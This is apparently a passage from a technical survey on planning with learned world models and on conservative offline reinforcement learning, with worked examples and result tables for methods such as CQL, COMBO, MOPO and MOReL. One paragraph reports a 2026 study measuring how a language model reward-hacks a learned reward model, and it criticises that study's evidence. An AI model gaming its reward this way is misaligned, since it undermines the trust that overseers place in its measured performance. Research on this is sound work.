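| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6 | 67 | 52 |
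| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0 | 100 | 92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and five of those gains were statistically significant. It brought no significant gain in the other six, and success fell in five of them. Tian and colleagues advise leaving those planners as they are. A user therefore has to measure the adversarial rate first, which takes about 50 problems and a way to restart each one from the same state. The gain on Reacher was very small, possibly because the arm's motor torques don't simply add up within a block.

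Replanning removes much of the check's benefit on Wall. The released Wall procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and then allows a second plan. With two plans, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% after replanning.

To find out why the check works, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. After 10 iterations of plain CEM, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 iterations only 44% did, so CEM was choosing candidates mostly by model error. With the check, 80% still carried over after 20 iterations.

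They also tried a penalty for disagreement among five dynamics models, the released one and four they retrained. The penalty raised CEM's success on Wall to 61%, compared with 76% for the check. If the retrained models learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would have made the same mistake, so their disagreement would not have revealed it. Wall may therefore be an unusually hard test for such a penalty.

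The check is also a learned network that a planner might exploit. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, although it rose from 79% to 82% on the cube task. The drop on Wall could mean that a long enough search finds plans that both networks get wrong.

*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) applies a similar test to world action models, which generate future states and actions together. Choosing rollouts whose actions and states are consistent with each other improved success on two sets of simulated robot tasks, without a critic or extra training.

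### Why a low prediction error doesn't ensure good plans

The Wall model had a normal validation loss, the usual measure of a world model's quality. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this measure can mislead. The true cost of the plan the planner chooses is at most 2e above that of the best plan, where e is the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans it considers.

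The proof has three steps. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus e. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of the plan with the lowest true cost, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The predicted cost of the plan with the lowest true cost is at most its true cost plus e.

A low validation loss does not limit the model's worst error over possible plans, because the loss averages errors over recorded sequences and the plans may be nothing like the recordings. A model could predict every recorded sequence perfectly and still predict that some unrecorded plan reaches the goal when it fails. The direction of the error also matters. An error that makes a bad plan look even worse does no harm, because the planner rejects the plan anyway.

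You et al. trained twelve models on PushT and TwoRoom, using three random seeds for each combination of task and training method. Three PushT models trained the same way had similar validation losses, from 0.0089 to 0.0103, but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. Success had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of prediction quality on the states that the planner's candidates reach. In one run, the version with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the one saved an epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

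Twelve runs are few for estimating correlations, and You et al. say the result needs more seeds. Their new measure also picked no better models than testing success directly would have. But it helps explain what others report. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for testing world models, found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans on PushT largely overlap.

Prediction error can also fall because the latent states have lost information. In an extreme example from *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning got worse on every task. If all images have nearly the same latent state, the next state is easy to predict, but the planner can't use the distance to the goal to compare plans.

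### Errors that all candidate plans share

Min and colleagues then looked at healthy models and split the prediction error into two parts. From one starting state, let pⱼ be the predicted end state of plan j and zⱼ the encoding of its real end state, and let p̄ and z̄ be their averages over all the plans. Then

average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² is the error that all plans share, and the remaining term is the error in how the plans differ. If the model places the cube 2 cm too far to the right after every plan, the whole error is shared.

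A constant error in the predicted states can change the ranking of plans, even though a constant error in their scores cannot. Suppose the goal is at 10 cm and two plans really end at 8 cm and 11 cm, so the second ends closer. If the model adds 2 cm to both end positions, it predicts 10 cm and 13 cm, and the planner chooses the first plan. In general, only the component of a shared shift along the line between the predicted end states can change their ranking.

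Min and colleagues tested four families of world models on four tasks, with 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task. In 14 of the 16 combinations, most of the prediction error was shared across plans. They used the real outcomes to correct either this shared error or the differences in error between plans. In six of the 14 combinations, correcting the differences gave a better ranking and better top-30 plans, even though it left more prediction error than correcting the shared part. Correcting the shared part was never reliably better in this test. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, where they executed the average of the selected plans, correcting the shared part worked better on PushT and Reacher. The usual training loss adds the two parts together, so it doesn't show which one is misleading the planner.

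For LeWorldModel on Reacher, ranking plans by their encoded real end states instead of their predicted end states raised the rank correlation with the true physical error from 0.464 to 0.975. On PushT, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631. Both rankings used the same latent distance. Across the four tasks, the two rankings had between 2.6 and 4.1 of their 30 best plans in common, compared with the 3 expected from random choice.

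On the cube task, the correlation was near zero for every model tested, even when using the real end states. The latent distance itself fails to score these candidates correctly, so more accurate predictions would not fix the problem. The candidates all came from the final iteration of a CEM search, so they may already have been very similar. That might explain why the same kind of distance still guided CEM to 64% success in the experiments by Tian and colleagues.

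Distant goals create another problem for the scorer. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning fails even with perfect predictions when the goal lies beyond the end of the rollout. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel for TwoRoom. The most accurate version did best with goals 25 steps away, but the least accurate did best with goals 100 steps away.

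Knowing which errors matter hasn't yet led to a reliable training method. Min and colleagues did 72 training runs with six objectives, some of which target the differences between plans. On Reacher, one of these reduced the relevant error by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points (uncertainty interval −8.1 to +3.5). None of the objectives they tested with CEM produced a confirmed gain over ordinary training.

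### Search error and model error

Plans can fail even when the planner isn't exploiting prediction errors. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues described earlier, CEM failed less than half as often with the same world models when it repeated one action throughout each block. The released CEM draws the five actions of a block independently, so they largely cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.89 for block averages in the PushT training data. The search therefore rarely tries the large, steady movements that the tasks need. When Yin and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the repeated actions from 1 to 0.45, the advantage disappeared.

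A failure counts as search error if another planner with the same model, scorer and number of rollouts would avoid it. The 55% given earlier is a lower limit on search error's share of the failures, and allowing for chance reduces it to 38%. The limit is 74% on the two navigation tasks and 34% on PushT.

Their definition includes plans that a planner chose because the model overrated them, since a different planner might have avoided those too. In one of their experiments, repeating actions led a planner that executes the single best-scored candidate, instead of the average of the elites, to exploit the model. On PushT, its successes fell from 52 to 34 in 96 episodes. In the 24 episodes they examined, the median predicted cost was 0.132 and the median true cost was 0.535, and 35% of the five-step movements were outside the training range. Repeated actions helped CEM, which averages its elites,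 and its predicted cost of 0.075 was close to the true cost of 0.081.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes using problems with a known solution. After a failed search, they have the world model predict the outcome of the known solution and compare its cost with the costs of CEM's candidates. If the known solution has the lowest cost, they call it a search failure, because CEM would have chosen that solution if it had tried it. If some candidate has an equal or lower cost, they call it a scoring failure. Metaworld, in the table below, is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

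| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

On Metaworld, the latent distance separated successes from failures well when applied to real end states, scoring 0.94 where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.54 on predicted end states. The known solutions had a true cost of 0 but an average-looking predicted cost of 0.58, while CEM's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32. All failures in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, were also scoring failures.

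The distinction predicts fairly well whether more search will help. With four times as many candidates, CEM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96 for DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 for JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The results for Wall and those of Tian and colleagues, who blamed exploited predictions there, can both be true of the same failure, although they seem to contradict each other. The model may give an adversarial plan a lower cost than the working plan CEM found earlier, and give the known solution a lower cost still. Jia and colleagues would call this a search failure because CEM never found the known solution, while Tian and colleagues would count it as a case of an adversarial plan.

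The mix of causes of failure also changes with the quality of the model. Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor with less and less numerical precision while keeping the PushT problems and the planner the same. Scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% with 6-bit numbers and 100% with 3-bit numbers.

When predictions are this unreliable, it can be better not to use the model. For each of 168 new Metaworld problems, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 most similar action sequences from recorded demonstrations. Executing the average of the 30 sequences solved 127 problems, while using the world model to choose among them solved at most 87. The retrieval used the target position of the robot's hand, and without it the average solved only 13.

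## Conservative value estimates

A better world model doesn't help when the critic overrates a state that the model predicts correctly. Conservative methods instead lower the critic's values where data are sparse, so a policy or planner has less to gain by going there. Most of these methods come from offline reinforcement learning.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual training loss. Their method, CQL, is easiest to follow for a critic that stores its values in a table. For one state, let π(a) be the probability that the tested policy takes action a, b(a) the share of that action in the recordings, and y(a) the usual training target. The simplest version of CQL minimises

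α × Σ π(a)Q(a) + ½ × Σ b(a)[Q(a) − y(a)]²,

where Σ runs over the actions and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the policy often takes. The other term pulls each value towards its target, and it pulls harder for actions that are common in the data. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each value is zero:

απ(a) + b(a)[Q(a) − y(a)] = 0, so Q(a) = y(a) − α × π(a)/b(a).

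Each value therefore drops by α times the ratio of the two probabilities. A refined version also rewards high values for the recorded actions, which changes the reduction to α × [π(a)/b(a) − 1]. Suppose the arm has three possible actions above the cube and α = 1:

| Action | Share in data | Policy's probability | Ratio | Reduction, simple version | Reduction, refined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
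| Swing sideways | 5% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Close the gripper | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 45% | 0% | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The policy swings half the time and closes the gripper half the time, so its average value drops by 5.5 in the simple version and by 4.5 in the refined one. In the refined version, the average reduction equals α × Σ [π(a) − b(a)]²/b(a). It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the policy chooses each action with the same probability as in the recordings. Bootstrapping then adds the discounted reductions from later steps. If every later state had the same reduction of 4.5 and γ = 0.9, the total would be 45.

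For the refined version, Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's average estimated value at each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The proof requires α to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound does not apply to single actions, and in the example the value of waiting ends up 1 above its target. It also does not cover states outside the dataset, where a planner's rollouts may well end. Even where the bound holds, the estimates can be far too low.

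The proof also assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state. If b(a) were zero, the penalty would push the value down without limit, because no data would pull it back up. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear critics and to some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

CQL usually replaces the policy's probabilities in the penalty with weights proportional to e^(Q(a)). An action valued at 9 then gets about 55 times the weight of one valued at 5, so the penalty falls mostly on the actions that a search for high values would choose.

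To test whether the values really are lower bounds, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the policy's true return from the critic's estimate on three datasets of the one-legged Hopper. They also tried the minimum over several ordinary critics:

| Dataset | CQL, refined | CQL, simple | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
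| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

CQL's estimates were below the true values every time, as intended, and the refined version's estimates were much closer to them. Value estimates from ensembles still exploded, even with 20 critics.

### Penalties on imagined data

CQL trains only on recorded states. COMBO, a method from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extends the idea to a critic that also learns from a world model's rollouts. It lowers values on imagined steps and raises them on recorded ones. Let ρ be the share of some state and action among the policy's imagined steps, d its share in the data, and f the fraction of real data in training. If the same policy generates all the rollouts, a tabular critic's value drops by

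β × (ρ − d) / [fd + (1 − f)ρ],

where β sets the strength. With β = 1 and f = 0.5, a step that occurs only in rollouts loses 2 and a step that occurs only in the data gains 2. One that is four times as common in rollouts as in the data loses 1.2, and one that is equally common in both keeps its value. COMBO would therefore do little about the missed grasps of the previous section, because held cubes are common in the data.

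COMBO trades part of CQL's guarantee for milder penalties. Its bound holds for the average over starting states, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may overestimate the value of individual recorded states. The method did best where the task required behaviour that the recordings lacked. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, but the new task rewarded jumping. COMBO reached a return of 5,309, compared with 741 for CQL and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. MOPO, which lowers predicted rewards where the world model is uncertain, reached 4,017.

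Yu and colleagues also ran COMBO in the latent space of a world model trained on camera images. On a door-opening task with only expert recordings, COMBO succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, while LOMPO, a latent method with an uncertainty penalty, never succeeded. When the data also included recordings of a partly trained policy, both methods succeeded every time. On four walking datasets, their scores were close, and each method scored higher on two.

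*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) penalises states instead of actions. The method uses a world model to predict one step ahead from each recorded state, then lowers the values of the predicted states, so that states just outside the data get low values. When values are stored in a table, a state's value falls by α(p/d − 1), where α is the penalty weight, p is the state's share of the predicted states and d is its share of the recorded ones. If a state with a wedged cube makes up 4% of the predicted states and 1% of the recorded ones, its value falls by 3α.

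Their lower bound holds on average over the distribution of penalised states. The designer can choose that distribution, so the bound is more general than COMBO's. But the theorem requires every penalised state to occur in the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover imagined states outside the data, which matter most to a planner.

COMBO penalises an imagined step in the same way whether the model predicted it well or badly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *DOMAIN* that this wastes accurate predictions. Their method draws the steps to penalise with probability proportional to ω × e^Q, where ω is larger for steps with larger model errors and Q is the step's estimated value. A step with three times the ω of another and a Q 2 points higher therefore receives 3 × e² ≈ 22 times as much of the penalty. A trained discriminator supplies ω, so the method depends on how well it detects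 model errors. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.8% on D4RL, which is small for the added complexity.

### Disagreeing critics and lower expectiles

The minimum over several critics, which RAVL uses against edge-of-reach states, is another conservative estimate. It works like a penalty on disagreement between the critics because, for independent normal errors, it is on average c standard deviations below the mean, where c is 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500.

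An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that this penalty alone could beat CQL, but that it needed 500 critics to learn stably on Hopper's medium data. This fits the explosion that Kumar and colleagues saw with 20 critics on the same kind of data. The need for so many critics seems surprising, since going from ten to 500 only doubles c.

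An and colleagues argue that taking the minimum of several critics' estimates protects against overestimation only in directions where the critics' slopes differ. Suppose three critics all value a recorded action at 5 and predict a gain of 2 per unit of extra gripper force. Half a unit more force then raises every estimate, and so the minimum, to 6, whether or not the extra force helps. Suppose their slopes for a sideways movement are −3, 0 and 3. Half a unit sideways then gives estimates of 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and the minimum falls to 3.5. Their method, EDAC, adds a training term that makes the slopes differ, which cut the number of critics needed to about a tenth.

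*UNIQ* (2026) points out that adding critics increases pessimism everywhere, including at actions whose values are estimated correctly, and proposes calibrating the amount of pessimism instead. It also notes that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with only two critics, can match or exceed EDAC.

LEQ, the method in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024), uses its loss function to make value estimates conservative. Squared error trains a critic towards the average of its targets. LEQ trains it towards a lower expectile, which gives more weight to targets below the estimate. For two equally likely targets of 0 and 10, the average is 5. The 0.1-expectile m solves 0.1 × (10 − m) = 0.9 × m, so it is 1. If both targets were 5, the expectile would also be 5, so the estimate falls below the average only where the targets vary. One drawback is that targets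 can also vary by chance, which lowers the estimate even when the critic has plenty of data.

In the ant mazes, LEQ's total score was 461.8 with its expectile and 338.9 with MOBILE's penalty on disagreement among critics instead. Both versions used λ-returns, which combine targets computed over different numbers of steps. Without λ-returns, the scores were 373.5 with the expectile and 339.0 with the penalty, so most of the expectile's advantage depended on λ-returns.

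### Benchmark scores since 2020

In 2020, CQL was the only method in its comparison to make real progress on the larger ant mazes, and in 2021 COMBO had the best score on 9 of D4RL's 12 running datasets. Newer methods have since overtaken both. Ni and colleagues, who developed NEUBAY, collected scores for the three running robots, and the table averages them across robots. VIPO, a conservative method with a world model, had the highest overall average in their comparison.

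| Dataset type | CQL (2020) | COMBO (2021) | EDAC (2021) | LEQ (2024) | VIPO (2025) | NEUBAY (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Medium | 62.8 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
| Medium-expert | 100.3 | 101.5 | 110.6 | 106.8 | 113.6 | 115.0 |
| All 12 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 80.1 |

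Small differences between these scores mean little, because the COMBO figures come from its original paper, while the CQL figures are higher than those in early comparisons. Yu and colleagues, for example, listed CQL scores averaging 54.9 on the same 12 tasks.

The ranking also changes with the task. LEQ is unremarkable on the running robots but averaged 64.9 on the ant mazes, against 28.8 for NEUBAY. CQL uses no world model, and its original scores on the mazes average 50.6.

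All these methods train a policy and report its return. These scores don't show how accurate the critics would be when a planner uses them to compare thousands of imagined plans.

### What conservatism costs

A penalty on rare actions also holds back good ones. Suppose a grasp is worth 6, a push is worth 3, and only 2% of the recorded actions in this state are grasps. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the return minus the penalty α × Σ [π(a) − b(a)]²/b(a). For this single choice, the best policy under the penalty grasps with probability

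0.02 + 0.0294/α,

up to a maximum of 1. At α = 1 it grasps only 5% of the time, at α = 0.1 it grasps 31% of the time, and from α = 0.03 downwards it always grasps. If the grasp were really worth 1 and the critic had overrated it at 6, the formula would give the same answers. The penalty depends on how rare an action is and can't tell a neglected opportunity from a mistake.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for the simulated walker and cheetah, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) did worse as the random share grew. This may be because good actions are rarer in such mixtures, but the agent also has less expert data to learn from.

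The best α in the grasping example depends on whether the grasp is good, which an offline agent can't test. Ni and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their method in the real simulator, which they describe as common practice. Benchmark scores therefore tend to overstate how well methods with sensitive settings would perform without such tuning. Yu and colleagues tuned COMBO from the data alone. From a small set of candidates, they picked the settings that gave imagined steps the lowest average value relative to recorded ones. This guards against overestimation, but a stronger penalty directly lowers this relative value, so the rule may select a stronger penalty than the task needs.

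For a planner, the most serious weakness is that a lower bound on an average need not hold at the state that search selects. Subtracting the same amount from every plan's score satisfies such a bound without changing the planner's choice. Even a penalty applied only to off-distribution plans can be too small. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, 1% were off-distribution, with true returns of −3 and critic errors with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose a conservative critic lowers the scores of these plans by 5, so that they are 5 too low on average. An off-distribution plan still wins if its error exceeds about 13.4, and the chance that at least one does is about 30%. Lowering the scores by 10 reduces this chance to about 1%. The penalty therefore has to grow with the amount of search, and one that was safe for training a policy may not be safe for a planner.

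Conservative training may also backfire when an agent later learns online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on pairs of better and worse answers at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training kept the model near its starting point. They then trained each version further against a learned reward model and tested its real accuracy on school maths problems. Their measure of reward hacking, where the learned reward rises more than real performance, was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 from the least to the most conservative version. The evidence is weak because the study used only three settings and one family of models, reported no error bars, and found that the learned reward mostly rose less than real performance did. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of variety in the conservative model's answers, but the measured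 variety was almost the same in all three versions, and their proof shows that variety should increase with conservatism.

### Long rollouts without explicit conservatism

NEUBAY, which Ni and colleagues published in December 2025, uses no penalty and instead controls overestimation with the long rollouts described earlier. A conservative agent optimises for the worst world that fits the data, while NEUBAY maximises the average return over many plausible worlds, represented by 100 learned models. Each rollout uses one model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer which world it is in.

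Suppose gripping the cube by a corner is worth 8 if it works, and half of the models predict that it works while the other half predict that it fails. In every model, an ordinary grasp is worth 5 if tried first and 4 after a failed corner grip. An agent that maximizes its worst-case value takes the ordinary grasp and gets 5. An agent with a memory can try the corner first and switch to the ordinary grasp if that fails, for an average of ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6.

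Ni and colleagues use a two-armed slot machine to compare an agent penalized for uncertainty with a Bayesian agent. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the first agent never tries the other arm, however good it is. The Bayesian agent tries it briefly and keeps the better one. It loses a little if the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. This approach depends on failed attempts being tolerable, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back for safety-critical uses.

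Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Its success depended on the data:

| Kind of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY scored 54.2 on Hopper's medium data, which are narrow, while EDAC scored 101.6. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8. Averaged over the 12 running datasets, a mild penalty made almost no difference (80.4 compared with 80.1), and the strongest one lowered the score to 57.4. In the ant mazes, every penalty tested hurt performance. The datasets that gained most each needed a different penalty strength, so the penalty would again have to be tuned for each dataset.

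The effect of memory also varied. Removing memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's running-robot tasks and from 43.2 to 1.3 on four ant mazes, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's narrower datasets.

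## Penalties for disagreement among learned dynamics models

Like NEUBAY, most other offline methods with a world model train several dynamics models, but they treat disagreement among these models as a sign of uncertainty and lower the reward where the disagreement is large.

### How an ensemble shows ignorance

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four networks on the same recordings, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The networks make similar predictions on familiar steps because they were all trained to match the same recorded outcomes, but their predictions diverge far from the recordings, where there is no data to correct them.

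A prediction can also be uncertain because the world is random. On a rough table, the same push may move the cube by 1 cm or by 3 cm, however much data the agent has. Many methods therefore train each network i to predict a normal distribution with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The variance of the combined prediction is

(average of σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ).

The average of σᵢ² estimates the randomness in the world, and the variance of the means measures the disagreement among the models. More data should reduce only the disagreement.

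Chua and colleagues brought such ensembles into planning in 2018 with PETS, which searches with CEM and averages each plan's return over the models' predictions. Averaging reduces the effect of a single model's error but does not penalize plans on which the models disagree.

### A penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on imagined steps with the reward

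r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models predict how many centimetres each of two actions will move the cube towards its goal, and u is the standard deviation of their predictions:

| Action | Five predictions | Mean | u | Penalised reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
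| Hard shove | 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 | 3.0 | 2.28 | 0.72 |

Without a penalty the agent shoves the cube, and with λ = 1 it pushes gently. The choice changes at λ = 0.45, so a penalty weaker than that would still leave the agent shoving the cube.

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return, provided that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Here the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ). An error of u at one step can therefore inflate the return by at most γu/(1 − γ), and λ = γ/(1 − γ) is enough to cancel it. The policy with the highest penalised return then satisfies

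true return ≥ return(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π,

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined path. The factor of 2 is there because the model may underrate π by λε(π), and the penalty takes off the same amount again. With γ = 0.9, λ is 9. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 0.1, and the guaranteed loss compared with π is at most 1.8 out of a largest possible return of 10. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

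Nobody can compute such a u without knowing the true dynamics, so MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement as the typical choice for methods in MOPO's style, but MOPO's own penalty doesn't measure it. If all five networks predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 for both actions above, MOPO would subtract the same amount from each action's reward and still choose the shove.

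Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement, no penalty, and the model's true error, which they took from the simulator. These are average returns. In the two tasks on the right, the recordings show ordinary running, but the reward is for jumping or for running at an angle of 30 degrees:

| Penalty | Cheetah, medium-replay | Walker, medium-replay | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
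| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

On the cheetah's medium-replay data, the penalty made the results steadier without changing their average, but it was essential for the new tasks. Knowing the true error didn't help with jumping, so a better estimate of uncertainty would have helped little there. A penalty can discourage a policy from relying on bad predictions, but it can't replace missing data. On the ant task, MOPO generalised less well to larger angles, with a return of 2,571 at 45 degrees, 841 at 60 and −503 at 90. The best recorded episode at 90 degrees earned 839.

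### Ending the rollout

MOReL sets a threshold on the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. In the example, the largest distances are 0.2 cm for the push and 6 cm for the shove. A threshold of 1 cm would rule out the shove however much progress the models predicted, whereas MOPO would accept it if the mean predicted progress were high enough.

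The guarantee again depends on knowing where the model is accurate. Kidambi and colleagues call an action in some state "known" if the model's error there is certain to be at most α. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound on the shortfall from the best possible return includes the terms

39,600 × α + 200 × (expected 0.99ᵀ),

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. If that happens after 100 steps, the T term is 73, and after 500 steps it is only 1.3. But no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the bound is empty unless α is below about 0.5%.

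Policies trained in the same models without any safeguard at first did about as well as earlier offline methods. On Hopper, the cheetah and the walker, their performance then often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while MOReL's stayed stable. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL's running robots, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. That difference is little evidence of HALT's effect, because Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no HALT state in MOReL's released code. They also note that MOReL's scores come from a newer version of D4RL with better Hopper data.

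*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts, but uses an energy-based transition model. Its end state gives zero reward instead of a large negative one, which deters the agent only if continuing would yield a positive return.

### Disagreement that changes the value

Some disagreements don't matter. Five models may predict five different final angles for the cube when every angle is equally good for the task. A disagreement of 2 mm about the gripper may decide whether the grasp succeeds. MOBILE, from Sun et al. (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalises disagreement about the critic's training target,

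r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

instead of disagreement about the next state s′. If the critic values the five predicted angles at 5 each, the penalty is zero. If three models predict a held cube worth 6 and two predict a missed one worth 1, the standard deviation of the values is 2.45, and with γ = 0.9 that of the targets is 2.2.

Sun et al. report that this measure was much closer to the true error in the target than the alternatives they tested. But it depends on the critic, so the penalty disappears if the critic wrongly gives a held cube and a missed one the same value. The penalty also disappears if the dynamics are perfect, and in that case MOBILE's scores collapsed on most datasets, as described earlier.

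MOBILE estimates the spread from ten sampled next states. For normally distributed targets, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about 23%, so the penalty is noisy. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) calculates the penalty without sampling. It passes a mean and a variance through the critic layer by layer, approximating each layer's output by a normal distribution. Training converged faster and final performance stayed about the same, so the noise seems to have slowed training more than it hurt final performance.

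### A model that works against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduces RAMBO, a method that needs no estimate of uncertainty. RAMBO alternates between training the policy to raise its value in the model and training the model to lower that value. The model must also fit the recorded steps, so it can become pessimistic only where data are missing. If the models that fit the data well enough include the true dynamics, the policy's value under the worst of them is a lower bound on its true value. RAMBO finds this worst model only approximately, and it uses the learned critic to estimate which predictions are bad for the policy.

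*VIPO* starts from a similar distrust of uncertainty estimates. It trains the model to reduce inconsistencies between value estimates as well as prediction errors.

### Replaying exploitative policies in the simulator

How well MOPO and MOReL work depends on how closely their penalties track the model's real errors. Lu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In one test, they trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and measured the ensembles' errors on data that other policies had collected.

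For a harder test, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned models without a penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They recorded imagined rollouts of these policies and the value of each penalty at every step. They then loaded each imagined state into the real simulator, applied the same action, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

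The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error. The ensemble's standard deviation is the square root of the combined variance given earlier, so it includes both randomness and disagreement.

| Penalty | Cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Cheetah, exploitative | Hopper, exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
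| Largest distance between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One network compared with the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

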